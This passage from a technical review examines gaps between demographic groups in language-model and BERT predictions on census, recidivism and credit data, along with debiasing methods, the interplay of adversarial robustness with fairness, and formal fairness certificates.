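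Tabular models can also make unequal errors, so such errors do not prove that pretraining is at fault. On COMPAS, about 49% of Black defendants and 61% of the others did not reoffend, so a perfect model would have a gap of 0.12. The random forest, which had no pretraining, had a gap of 0.27. It used only a few columns, including earlier offences and the risk rating. If Black defendants have worse values in those columns on average, the forest will wrongly predict reoffending for more of them. GPT-3.5's gap without examples was 0.42, which is 0.15 larger than the forest's. That difference is a rough estimate of what pretraining and the prompt added.

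### Removing race, adding examples and flipping labels

When Liu and colleagues removed race from the COMPAS prompts, GPT-3.5's selection gap fell from 0.423 to 0.239, slightly below the random forest's. The model had evidently relied on the stated race. The prompt contained no examples, so the model must have learned to do this either in pretraining or in OpenAI's later training on human feedback.

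Giving GPT-3.5 more data from the task reduced the gaps. On Adult, 50 labelled examples lowered the selection gap from 0.399 to 0.257 and the gap in true positive rates from 0.483 to 0.271. Fine-tuning on the whole training set lowered them to 0.190 and 0.071. The selection gap was then close to the 0.17 that a perfect model would have. The gap in true positive rates was below the neural network's 0.123, but the true positive rate for men had a standard deviation of 0.053 between runs, so the two models may not really differ.

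Liu and colleagues state in their abstract that the gaps remained larger than those of tabular models even after fine-tuning. Their results show this on German Credit but not on COMPAS, where the fine-tuned model had smaller gaps than both tabular models and was about five points less accurate.

Liu and colleagues also flipped the labels of the 50 examples, so that high earners appeared as low earners and the reverse. On Adult, the gap in true positive rates almost disappeared, ending at 0.037 in women's favour. They interpret this as further evidence that the bias is inherent in GPT-3.5. The smaller gap is weak evidence for that, because a model's gaps tend to shrink as its answers approach guesswork, whatever caused the gaps. Accuracy on Adult fell from 90% to 68% for women and from 78% to 61% for men. On COMPAS it fell to 48% and 41%, worse than guessing.

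With the labels flipped, roughly 87% of the women in the examples and 70% of the men would have appeared as high earners. A model that simply followed the examples would have classified a higher share of women as high earners, but GPT-3.5 still selected men more often, by 15 percentage points. The remaining gap seems to reflect an association between men and high income that the model had learned earlier.

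### Newer models and full training data

*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (Xinyue Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared newer language models with four tabular models: logistic regression, a random forest, a support vector machine and a neural network. The table shows the results before any attempt to reduce bias. Each pair lists the gap in selection rate, then the gap in true positive rate.

| Model | Adult accuracy | Adult gaps by sex | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gaps by race |
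|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four tabular models, average | 84.9% | 0.181, 0.096 | 64.6% | 0.287, 0.236 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 76.8% | 0.262, 0.179 | 64.3% | 0.608, 0.778 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 87.1% | 0.168, 0.055 | 67.5% | 0.432, 0.618 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 87.1% | 0.203, 0.119 | 64.5% | 0.229, 0.117 |

On Adult, one of the two fine-tuned language models has a larger gap between groups than the tabular average, and the other has a smaller one. On COMPAS, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini has a gap in true positive rates more than five times Qwen's, although both models were trained on the same records and GPT-4o-mini is more accurate.

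More capable models still had gaps between groups when used without training. GPT-5 was 83.3% accurate on Adult with no examples, but its true positive rates for men and women differed by 0.316, about three times the tabular average. The gap was 0.492 for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 0.142 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Weakening the link between race and outcome in the training records greatly reduced the gaps between groups. The researchers did this with a method called Correlation Tuning before fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on COMPAS. The selection gap fell from 0.432 to 0.117 and the gap in true positive rates from 0.618 to 0.051, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed little (0.670 to 0.664). A method designed for tables can therefore still reduce a large gap that came with the pretrained model or that fine-tuning failed to remove. When Liu and colleagues tried simple resampling, adding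 more records from the disadvantaged group, fine-tuned GPT-3.5's selection gap on COMPAS rose slightly, from 0.193 to 0.212.

With bias reduction applied to both kinds of model, the fine-tuned language models had smaller average gaps than the tabular models in 11 of 18 comparisons, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Xinyue Li and colleagues fine-tuned on a single split of each dataset and repeated only the testing, so their results don't show how much the gaps would vary between training runs. For DeBERTa on hate speech, the gaps varied a great deal between runs.

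A much smaller experiment found that fine-tuning can increase a gap between groups. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) predicted which of four levels of housing each of 471 homeless clients of a charity would reach. For each group and level, they measured how far the group's true positive rate was from the overall rate, then averaged the differences.

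| Model | Accuracy | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, no training | 23.2% | 0.012 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned, with summaries of case notes | 68.6% | 0.021 |
| Random forest | 61.2% | 0.071 |

The untrained model was wrong about three-quarters of the clients, although it looks the fairest. After fine-tuning, the difference between groups matched the random forest's, and adding summaries of outreach workers' notes reduced it. The notes may give models that read text an advantage, since the random forest had no access to them. But the test set had only about 71 people, roughly 14 of them women, spread over four outcomes, so one or two clients could change these differences substantially.

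### Why balanced test sets flatter a model

Some researchers test on equal numbers of men and women, with equal numbers of high and low earners in each group. This removes the difference in base rates, so any remaining gap must come from the model or its prompt. However, the gap measured this way is a poor guide to the gap in a real population.

Xinyue Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 512 balanced records from Adult and on a random sample of the same size. Averaged over nine prompting methods, including one with no examples, the selection gap between men and women was 0.074 on the balanced data and 0.162 on the random sample. The gap in true positive rates hardly changed (0.093 and 0.089), as expected if base rates caused the difference in the selection gap. For race, both gaps roughly doubled on the random sample, but a random sample of that size contains only about a dozen high earners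 who are not white, so the true positive rate for that group is very uncertain.

*DecodingTrust* (2023) used test data with equal base rates to measure the effect of the examples in the prompt. The researchers gave GPT models 32 labelled Adult records and varied how unequal the groups' outcomes were in those records. In one series of tests, the selection gap ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 depending on the examples. Examples can carry over the base rates of their source dataset to a population where those rates don't apply.

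### Risk scores from census records

A bank or an agency may want a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a score is calibrated if it matches how often the outcome occurs, so that 60% of the people who score 0.6, for example, have the outcome. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested the calibration of 17 language models without fine-tuning them, mainly on predicting whether a person in the 2018 American Community Survey earned more than $50,000. For comparison, they trained logistic regression and XGBoost on 1.5 million records.

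The gap was largest for the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x22B, which scored Black people 0.17 lower on average than Asian people with the same true probability of a high income. For Yi 34B, the gap was 0.13. Base rates cannot explain these gaps, because the comparison holds the true probability fixed. If an Asian applicant and a Black applicant each had a 60% chance of a high income, and the model scored them at 0.60 and 0.43, a threshold of 0.5 would accept only the Asian applicant.

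Most of the other models had much smaller differences, and some base models (those without instruction tuning) gave Black people scores that were too high. The direction and size of racial bias in this task therefore depend on the model and are not fixed by pretraining on web text.

The form of the question also mattered. Cruz and colleagues first offered two answers, "A" and "B", and used the model's probability for each. They then asked the model to state a numerical probability. The second prompt reduced GPT-4o mini's average calibration error from 0.24 to 0.05 and raised its accuracy from 74% to 78%, but it lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 70B from 70% to 54%. With the multiple-choice prompt, the instruction-tuned Gemma models predicted a high income for everyone, so their selection gaps would have been zero even though their accuracy was 37%.

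### The same loan application in different formats

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested whether the format of a record affects fairness between men and women. They used loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States, with 614 to 1,451 applications in each set. The same applicant could appear as a JSON record, as "age is 32, sex is female", as a natural sentence beginning "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan", or as an HTML or LaTeX table.

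Two formats, the "age is 32" style and the natural sentence, tended to give better predictions but larger gaps between men and women. No format was best for every model and country. For example, instruction tuning made Gemma fairer on the American data in some formats and less fair in others. Adding eight examples to the prompt improved predictions, but in some formats it produced gaps in true positive rate of more than 0.10 on the Ghanaian data. The facts about each applicant stayed the same, so the differences between formats come from how those facts were presented.

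The size of the format effect is uncertain because the test sets were small. Azime and colleagues included a model that guesses at random, and although it has no real preference for men or women, its measured gap in true positive rates was 0.38 on the German data and 0.35 on the American data. The largest gap they report for a language model in the JSON format is 0.17, well within what chance can produce. Their conclusion that training on financial text may amplify gender bias is based mainly on gaps of 0.16 and 0.06 for one model, so it needs a larger test.

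Many of the language models had gaps of exactly zero, and Llama-3-8B had no gap in any country. But models often approved or refused everyone, which also produces a gap of zero, and in the JSON format no language model predicted better than logistic regression. The comparison with logistic regression has a problem on the Ghanaian data, because the listed columns include the amount granted as a share of the amount requested, which a bank knows only after deciding on the loan.

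An analysis of which words influenced the models also found that, on the American data, the loan's identification number strongly affected most decisions. A developer who turns every column into text without checking it can let an arbitrary string influence the model's output.

### Methods that reduce the gap

Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, compared four ways to equalise selection rates without labelled training data:

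- **Optimised instructions.** A language model writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, sees the resulting selection rates and tries again, for 100 rounds.
- **Tuned vectors.** Training adjusts 50 vectors at the start of the prompt, with a penalty for unequal selection rates.
- **Chosen examples.** The prompt includes similar people of the same sex, with a set share of positive labels for each sex.
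- **Self-correction.** The model classifies 40 people, compares the selection rates and changes some borderline answers if they differ by more than 15 points.

The results for Adult show each method's trade-offs. The selection ratio is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates. The last column gives the corresponding ratio for equalised odds.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Selection ratio | Equalised odds ratio |
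|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary prompt | 83% | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B, optimised instruction | 81% | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B, chosen examples | 80% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned vectors | 75% | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet, ordinary prompt | 79% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet, self-correction | 73% | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Using chosen examples brought Mistral close to parity but lowered its accuracy by three points, while self-correction lowered Claude Sonnet's by six. With base rates of 13% and 30%, a perfect model would have a selection ratio of about 0.43, so raising the ratio above 0.9 requires predictions that differ from the recorded outcomes. Whether that is desirable depends on why the incomes differ, but it can make error rates less equal between groups. For Llama 8B, an optimised instruction raised the selection ratio from 0.78 to 0.94 but lowered the equalised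 odds ratio from 0.90 to 0.79.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Cherepanova and colleagues chose the best prompts by measuring selection rates on the test set itself and comparing accuracy on only 50 labelled people. The tabular model they included, CatBoost with a fairness constraint, also had just 50 training examples, so its result (76% accuracy and a ratio of 0.57) doesn't show how tabular models compare when data are plentiful. Choosing examples by sex also conflicts with individual fairness, because changing only a person's recorded sex changes the examples in the prompt and may change the model's answer.

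Simpler ways of choosing examples have given mixed results. Hu, Liu and Du (2024), in *Strategic Demonstration Selection for Improved Fairness in LLM In-Context Learning*, report that including people from minority groups among the examples improves fairness. When Xinyue Li and colleagues drew all 16 examples from the disadvantaged group, with half labelled favourably, GPT-4o-mini's selection gap by race was wider than with random examples on COMPAS (0.505 compared with 0.393) but narrower on Adult (0.108 compared with 0.124). Liu, Sun and colleagues, in *Fair-CCD*, describe the gains from choosing examples as highly unstable across models and tasks.

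### The missing measurements for BERT

BERT-style models can classify serialised tables well enough to make gaps between groups worth studying. Yan and colleagues compared the predictive quality of TP-BERTa, their RoBERTa-based model, with that of boosted trees and other tabular models. Xuran Li's team fine-tuned four encoders on Adult records and counted unfair pairs of records under attack. Neither result shows whether BERT recognises high-earning women as often as high-earning men.

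BERT learns the task from labelled records, so the closest evidence comes from fine-tuned generative models rather than prompted ones. On Adult, the fine-tuned models had gaps between groups close to those of tabular models, so a BERT model trained on the same records may well have similar gaps. On COMPAS, the results for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen differ too much to support any prediction about BERT.

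Researchers could fill this gap in the evidence with little effort by training pretrained BERT, a copy of it with random starting weights, and several tabular models on the same records, then reporting each group's base rate, selection rate, and true and false positive rates. They could measure the template's effect by retraining BERT on the same facts in several formats, using enough random seeds to distinguish the effect of format from ordinary variation between runs.

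## Whether robustness and fairness help or hinder each other

Training a model to resist attacks can narrow the gaps between groups, leave them unchanged or widen them, and making a model's errors more equal across groups may make it easier to attack. The theoretical results concern different changes to a model and different measures of success, which is why they seem to contradict one another. Few of the experiments use BERT-style models. In the most relevant one, training BERT to withstand word swaps roughly halved its gaps on online comments and reduced them slightly on biographies.

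Robustness and fairness do not conflict for a single record, since Xuran Li and colleagues proved that robust individual fairness is the two requirements combined. Conflicts arise between groups, because a decision boundary that works well for one group may work poorly for another.

### Equal errors can put more people near the boundary

*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shows that equalising error rates can move a model's decision boundary so that more people's records lie close to it. A small change to a record near the boundary is enough to move it into the other class.

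They prove this for a classifier that sees one number per person and predicts the positive class above a threshold θ. Suppose two groups are equally large. Group A's values follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and group B's have mean 1 and a larger standard deviation, K. Everyone in A belongs in the negative class and everyone in B in the positive class. The error rates are equal at

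θ = μ_A + (μ_B − μ_A)/(K + 1),

where μ_A and μ_B are the means. For K = 2 this gives −0.33, whereas the most accurate threshold is 0.24. If an attacker can move every value by 0.2, the threshold with the fewest errors under attack is 0.39. The model implies these error rates:

| Threshold | A, before attack | B, before attack | A, under attack | B, under attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
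| Most accurate (0.24) | 10.8% | 35.2% | 15.0% | 38.9% | 27.0% |
| Equal errors (−0.33) | 25.2% | 25.2% | 32.0% | 28.5% | 30.3% |
| Most robust (0.39) | 8.2% | 38.1% | 11.6% | 42.0% | 26.8% |

Fairness and robustness require moving the threshold in opposite directions. Switching from the most accurate threshold to the equal-error threshold raises the share of group A for whom the attack causes new errors from 4.2% to 6.8%, and lowers it for group B from 3.8% to 3.3%. Average error under attack rises from 27.0% to 30.3%, and about two-thirds of that rise comes from extra mistakes that the equal-error threshold makes even without an attack.

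When two equally large groups, A and B, have the same error rate, as many people in A fall above the threshold as people in B fall below it. Half of everyone is therefore on each side, so the threshold is the median, and no other point has a smaller average distance to all the values.

The proof depends on the groups differing in spread. If the spreads were equal (K = 1), all three thresholds would be 0 and the conflict would disappear. The proof also assumes that group and true class are identical, as if every man earned more than $50,000 and no woman did. In real demographic data, both classes occur in both groups, so equalising the errors could move the boundary away from people rather than towards them.

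Tran and colleagues also trained image classifiers with a penalty for unequal losses between groups. A stronger penalty brought the test images closer to the decision boundary, and the errors caused by attacks rose by up to 9%. Replacing the usual loss with one that cannot exceed 1 reduced the problem, because it limited how much a few badly misclassified images could shift the boundary.

### Some groups are easier to attack

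Two groups can have equal error rates and still differ in how easily an attack changes their predictions. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measure this robustness gap for a group P and a budget τ as

RB(P, τ) = |Pr(d(x) > τ, given x in P) − Pr(d(x) > τ, given x not in P)|,

where d(x) is the distance from x to the boundary. Only correctly classified people count. In their drawn example, a classifier is right about everyone, but an attacker can change 70% of the predictions in one group and 30% in the other. A different boundary is also right about everyone and leaves 30% of each group exposed, so in that case closing the gap costs nothing.

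Equalising errors can also widen this gap. In the threshold example above, the attack changes 4.7% of the correct predictions in group A and 5.8% in group B at the most accurate threshold. At the equal-error threshold, it changes 9.1% in group A and 4.4% in group B.

Nanda and colleagues found such gaps in many image classifiers. In models that predict age from a photograph, images of Black people tended to be closer to the boundary than images of other people. Nobody can calculate the exact distance for a deep network, so they used the smallest change that an attack could find, which is never smaller than the true distance. They tested this method on logistic regression, where the exact distance is known. The attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of 151 cases. A second method, which gives a lower limit on the distance, was right in 101.

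Networks pretrained on general photographs already had robustness gaps between groups after one pass through the new training data, and some of these gaps remained at the end of training. A network trained from scratch had almost no gap after one pass, but its accuracy was still close to chance. Pretraining on text might affect BERT similarly, but this is untested. Studies that attack BERT usually report one success rate for all texts, which hides any gap between groups. Reporting the rate separately for each group, with the same limit on how many words the attack can change, would show whether a gap exists.

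### When resisting one attack helps against another

*On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, ICML 2025) argues, more hopefully, that resistance to attacks on accuracy improves resistance to attacks on fairness, and vice versa. An earlier version, *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023), gives the argument in detail.

An attack on accuracy pushes each person's score away from the true outcome. An attack on fairness tries to widen the difference in selection rates between two groups, so it raises scores in the group the model already favours and lowers them in the other.

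| Person | Attack on accuracy | Attack on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured group, favourable outcome | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Favoured group, unfavourable outcome | Raises the score | Raises the score |
| Other group, favourable outcome | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |
| Other group, unfavourable outcome | Raises the score | Lowers the score |

In the two middle rows the attacks are the same, so a model that resists one resists the other. For the other two rows, Chai and Wang compare each person with a similar person in the opposite group. Take a high earner in the favoured group whom the model classifies correctly. An attack on accuracy can change this person's score by at most

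ξ + Σₜ √n · α · K · dₜ.

Here ξ is how much an attack on fairness changes the score of a correctly classified high earner in the other group. The number of columns is n, the step size is α, and dₜ is the distance between the two records at step t. K limits how quickly the model's gradient can change from one record to the next, and is unrelated to the spread in the threshold example.

The guarantee is useful only if the groups overlap and the model is smooth. With 100 columns, ten steps of 0.01, K = 1 and a distance of 0.5, the second term alone is 0.5, half the full range of the score. The limit would then provide very little information about a real attack.

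The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound. Chai and Wang trained multilayer perceptrons on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a set of celebrity photographs. Ordinary fairness methods gave no protection under attack. On the photographs, a small perturbation widened one model's gap in true positive rates between young and older people from 0.03 to 0.86. Training on examples designed to reduce accuracy made the gaps grow more slowly under an attack on fairness, and adding a fairness constraint helped further. On Adult, training against attacks on fairness also protected accuracy.

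Equalised odds is a misleading measure in such tests because an attack on accuracy that makes every prediction wrong in both groups leaves an equalised odds gap of zero.

### A limit on the gap during robust training

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, separate the effects of robust training and a fairness constraint. They trained logistic regression and a small neural network on Adult, first normally and then on rows altered by projected gradient descent. A third version added a limit on the gap between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. They withheld the sex column from the models and used it only to apply the limit and measure the results.

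The test attack could shift six numerical columns, including age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. Occupation, marital status and the other categorical columns stayed fixed. Each cell below gives the result before the attack and then under it, averaged over three runs. Gaps are the men's rate minus the women's, in percentage points, and the limit is about 0.12.

| Model and training | Balanced accuracy | Selection gap | True positive gap |
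|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% → 64.1% | 19.0 → 23.9 | 12.2 → 14.0 |
| Logistic regression, robust | 74.0% → 71.9% | 18.5 → 19.2 | 17.3 → 16.1 |
| Logistic regression, robust with limit | 69.1% → 67.3% | 9.1 → 9.2 | −3.0 → −2.7 |
| Neural network, ordinary | 78.3% → 62.8% | 18.6 → 24.2 | 8.0 → 6.4 |
| Neural network, robust | 77.5% → 74.2% | 18.3 → 18.9 | 8.7 → 9.9 |
| Neural network, robust with limit | 74.3% → 71.1% | 10.0 → 9.6 | −8.7 → −9.8 |

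Robust training almost stopped the attack from widening the selection gap, but it did not reduce the original gap of 18 to 19 points. The limit halved that gap but lowered balanced accuracy by three to five points.

The limit also reversed the gap in true positive rates, so the models recognised high-earning women more often than high-earning men. For logistic regression, the reversal in the table is smaller than the variation between runs. The reversal is much clearer at the tightest limit, about 0.07, where the true positive rate under attack was higher for women than for men by about 20 points with logistic regression and 22 points with the neural network.

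This can happen because the groups have different base rates. Suppose 30% of men and 13% of women have high incomes, and the model wrongly selects 5% of the low earners in each group. If it correctly selects 40% of the high-earning men, it selects 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 15.5% of all men. To select the same share of women, it must correctly select about 86% of the high-earning women. Rivas and Frank prove more generally that equal selection rates are compatible with any difference in true positive rates, in either direction.

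The selection gap narrowed mostly because logistic regression selected fewer men, which the size of the gap alone doesn't show. With the limit of 0.12, its selection rate was 8.4 points lower for men and only 1.0 point higher for women than after robust training alone.

### Why these results can all be true

Tran and colleagues add a fairness constraint to an ordinary model and ask how many errors it makes under attack. Chai and colleagues make a model robust and ask how far an attack can then widen the gaps between groups. A fairness constraint could increase errors under attack, and robust training could still keep those gaps stable.

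The results on Adult support the second claim but do not clearly support the first. After robust training, the attack reversed 2.4% of logistic regression's correct predictions and 3.3% of the neural network's. With the fairness limit added, the figures were 1.9% and 3.0%. The limit made the models less accurate but no easier to attack. This is only an indirect test of the argument about the decision boundary, because Rivas and Frank limited selection rates instead of equalising errors, and they did not try the limit without robust training.

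Robust training can also make a model less fair before any attack. Rivas and Frank cite an earlier experiment by Sooksatra and Rivas in which robust training increased a measure of unequal error rates on Adult. That does not contradict the theorem, which limits how much an attack can change a gap, not how large the gap was before the attack. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same warning, but its example is hate speech detectors that flag harmless African American English, a bias that can occur without robust training.

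None of these experiments used a BERT-style model. The two that found some groups closer to the decision boundary used images, the test of the parity limit used a tabular dataset, and Chai and Wang used three tabular datasets and one image dataset. The attacks in these experiments change the input in small numerical steps, whereas swapping a word can change BERT's input by a large amount at once, so the results may not carry over to BERT.

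### Training BERT to withstand word swaps

Pruksachatkun and colleagues compared BERT with a small convolutional network on Jigsaw comments and biographies. They also tested whether robust training makes the two models fairer, using a different training method for each model.

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method used for the convolutional network, encloses the vectors of each word and its permitted substitutes in a box. It passes these boxes through the network to calculate an upper limit on the loss over all combinations of substitutes, and training then lowers that limit. SAFER, the method used for BERT, randomly replaces words during training. It certifies a prediction if the correct class leads by a large enough margin over many random replacements.

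The substitutes were words with similar vectors. For the convolutional network, the substitutes for "girl" included "women" but not "boy", so training did not directly teach the network to ignore gender. Another version of each method added pairs such as "he" and "she".

As before, the Jigsaw score in the table is the chance that the model rates a toxic comment above a harmless one, and the gaps are the summed distances of the groups' rates from the overall rates. The Jigsaw gap combines true and false positive rates for groups defined by gender and sexual orientation. The gap for biographies uses only true positive rates for men and women.

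| Model and training | Jigsaw score | Jigsaw gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, ordinary | 0.957 | 0.508 | 78.7% | 0.131 |
| With IBP | 0.913 | 0.184 | 74.3% | 0.127 |
| With IBP and gender pairs | 0.947 | 0.237 | 74.9% | 0.104 |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.914 | 0.553 | 79.6% | 0.148 |
| With SAFER | 0.918 | 0.286 | 74.4% | 0.134 |
| With SAFER and gender pairs | 0.968 | 0.347 | 76.1% | 0.097 |

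SAFER nearly halved BERT's fairness gap on Jigsaw without lowering its score. On biographies, it narrowed the gap slightly and lowered accuracy by five points, but it made BERT far more robust, raising the share of biographies with a certified correct prediction from 16.4% to 72.6%.

Adding gender pairs helped on biographies but widened the gap on Jigsaw. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the pairs cover only men and women, while the Jigsaw groups include transgender, gay and bisexual people.

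The improvement on Jigsaw may be partly an artefact of the measure, since a model that never flags a comment has no gap in false positive rates. After IBP, the convolutional network's summed gap was only 0.005, which could mean that it treats groups alike or that it rarely flags anything. The Jigsaw score doesn't show which, because it depends on how the model ranks comments, not on the threshold for flagging them. The false positive rates for each group would show this, but the results include only the summed gaps.

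An analysis of influential words somewhat supports the fairness explanation. Among the five most influential words in each of 182 comments, gendered words appeared 69 times for ordinary BERT and 37 times after SAFER. The comments were ones that an ordinary model had wrongly flagged and a robust one had classified correctly, so the comparison favours robust training.

### Combining robust training with debiasing

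Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested this combination only on the convolutional network. Instance weighting changes how much each training example counts, to weaken the link between identity words and labels. HardDebias removes the gender direction from the word vectors. Adversarial debiasing trains a second network to predict the group and penalises the classifier when that prediction is correct. The table gives the gap first without IBP, then with it.

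| Debiasing method | Jigsaw gap | Biographies gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 → 0.184 | 0.131 → 0.127 |
| Instance weighting | 0.505 → 0.165 | 0.118 → 0.113 |
| HardDebias | 0.525 → 0.459 | 0.106 → 0.101 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.491 → 0.473 | 0.114 → 0.112 |

Adding IBP to a debiasing method narrowed the gap in every row, and the paper therefore claims that the two work well together. But on Jigsaw, two of the three combinations had a much larger gap than IBP alone. On biographies, each debiasing method alone did better than IBP alone, and adding IBP narrowed the gap by at most 0.005, which could easily come from the random seed.

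A developer who only wants a smaller gap on biographies would do better with HardDebias alone, which has 76.7% accuracy, compared with 73.5% when combined with IBP. Adding IBP is worthwhile if robustness also matters, since it raises certified accuracy from 7.0% to 71.5%.

The retraining experiment by Xuran Li and colleagues roughly halved biased outcomes under attack, which also suggests that robust training can help BERT-style models. The experiment did not measure gaps in error rates.

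### Rewriting the training text

Qian and colleagues made RoBERTa less sensitive to demographic words by changing its training data. They used a model trained on 98,583 human rewrites to change the gender, race or age of people mentioned in a text. They applied it to RoBERTa's pretraining text and trained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. They also tried rewriting only the fine-tuning data. The table gives the average fairscore over five general language tasks, where fairscore is the share of predictions that change when the same rewriting model alters the input.

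| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 4.66% | 3.23% |
| FairBERTa | 3.57% | 3.19% |

Both changes helped, but rewriting the fine-tuning data achieved almost all of the improvement on its own. It also needs much less computation than pretraining, which ran for 500,000 steps on 256 graphics processors. With a tenth of the pretraining text, the benefit of combining the two changes was clearer, with a result of 3.39% compared with 4.08% for rewriting the fine-tuning data alone.

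FairBERTa was about as accurate as RoBERTa. On one test of internal bias, it showed far fewer biased associations than RoBERTa, but on another it showed less gender bias and more racial bias. The same model rewrote both the training text and the test examples, so FairBERTa's gains may be smaller on text rewritten by people. Qian and colleagues did not test the models with adversarial attacks or compare error rates between groups.

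### Erasing gender inside BERT

fairBERTs, the method of Jinfeng Li and colleagues, leaves the input alone and alters BERT's internal summary of it. A small network, the generator, produces a vector to add to the summary. A second network tries to guess from the altered summary whether the text concerns a man or a woman. The generator learns to make that guess fail while keeping the classifier's answer correct. Training also includes copies of the texts with the gendered words swapped.

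These are the results for BERT on Jigsaw comments:

| Method | Accuracy | Selection gap | True positive gap | Same prediction after swapping gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 93.3% | 0.067 | 0.082 | 84.8% |
| Masking gendered words | 89.1% | 0.024 | 0.032 | 100% |
| Penalising different scores for swapped texts | 89.1% | 0.016 | 0.018 | 98.9% |
| fairBERTs | 90.7% | 0.009 | 0.008 | 99.8% |

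fairBERTs almost removed the gaps at a cost of 2.6 points of accuracy. Its lead over the next-best method is less certain. Each gap in true positive rates compares 500 toxic comments about men with 500 about women, so its standard error is roughly 0.02.

The training data also made the problem unusually severe. About 87% of the toxic comments concerned women, compared with 16% of the harmless ones, which made gender a strong clue for ordinary BERT. On Yelp reviews, the original gaps were below 0.03, so there was little to improve.

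The vectors that fairBERTs adds are a kind of perturbation, but their purpose is to remove information. The last column of the table measures robustness to only one edit, swapping gendered words. Nobody searched for other edits that would make the model fail, so fairBERTs may be as vulnerable to TextFooler as ordinary BERT.

### What a fairness certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change to a given text alters the model's prediction, which a failed attack cannot establish. Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) produce such proofs in *Language Models That Walk the Talk* for small transformers that read records from the Adult dataset written as sentences.

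1. They train word vectors that place gendered words, such as "male" and "female", extremely close together, then keep those vectors fixed.
2. They train a transformer on top to predict income.
3. For each sentence, a program surrounds every word's vector with a region of radius ε. It calculates a set that must contain every output the model could give for vectors in those regions.
4. The program searches for the largest ε at which the predicted class provably stays the same.
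5. If that region is large enough to contain all the listed substitutes, the sentence gets a certificate.

The substitute words in the income task were the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and "female" among the trained vectors. The certificate covers every combination of these substitutes, but not other words, spelling errors or new sentence structures.

The method certified 90% of 50 sentences for a model with eight transformer blocks but only 12% for one with ten, although both models were 88% accurate. It never certifies a sentence wrongly, but it can fail to certify one that is safe, so the larger model may be less fair or just harder to verify. Chen and colleagues left out BERT because current methods cannot verify a model of its size in practice.

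These certificates also depend on the choice of word vectors. The vectors for "male" and "female" are almost the same, so the model has little opportunity to treat the two words differently. Like any test of individual fairness, a certificate does not measure gaps between groups.

If the list of substitute words is badly chosen, a robustness certificate could guarantee biased behavior. For a second model, which detects toxic comments, the list of toxic words included "gay". A certificate for that model guarantees that its prediction stays the same when "gay" is replaced with an insult, but a fair moderator would want the two treated differently.

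If census records follow a fixed template, a developer can get an exact guarantee for BERT without formal verification by running all ten combinations of sex and race for an Adult record and checking that the predictions match. Formal verification becomes necessary when the wording can also vary, because 50 substitutes for each of five words produce more than 300 million versions of one record.
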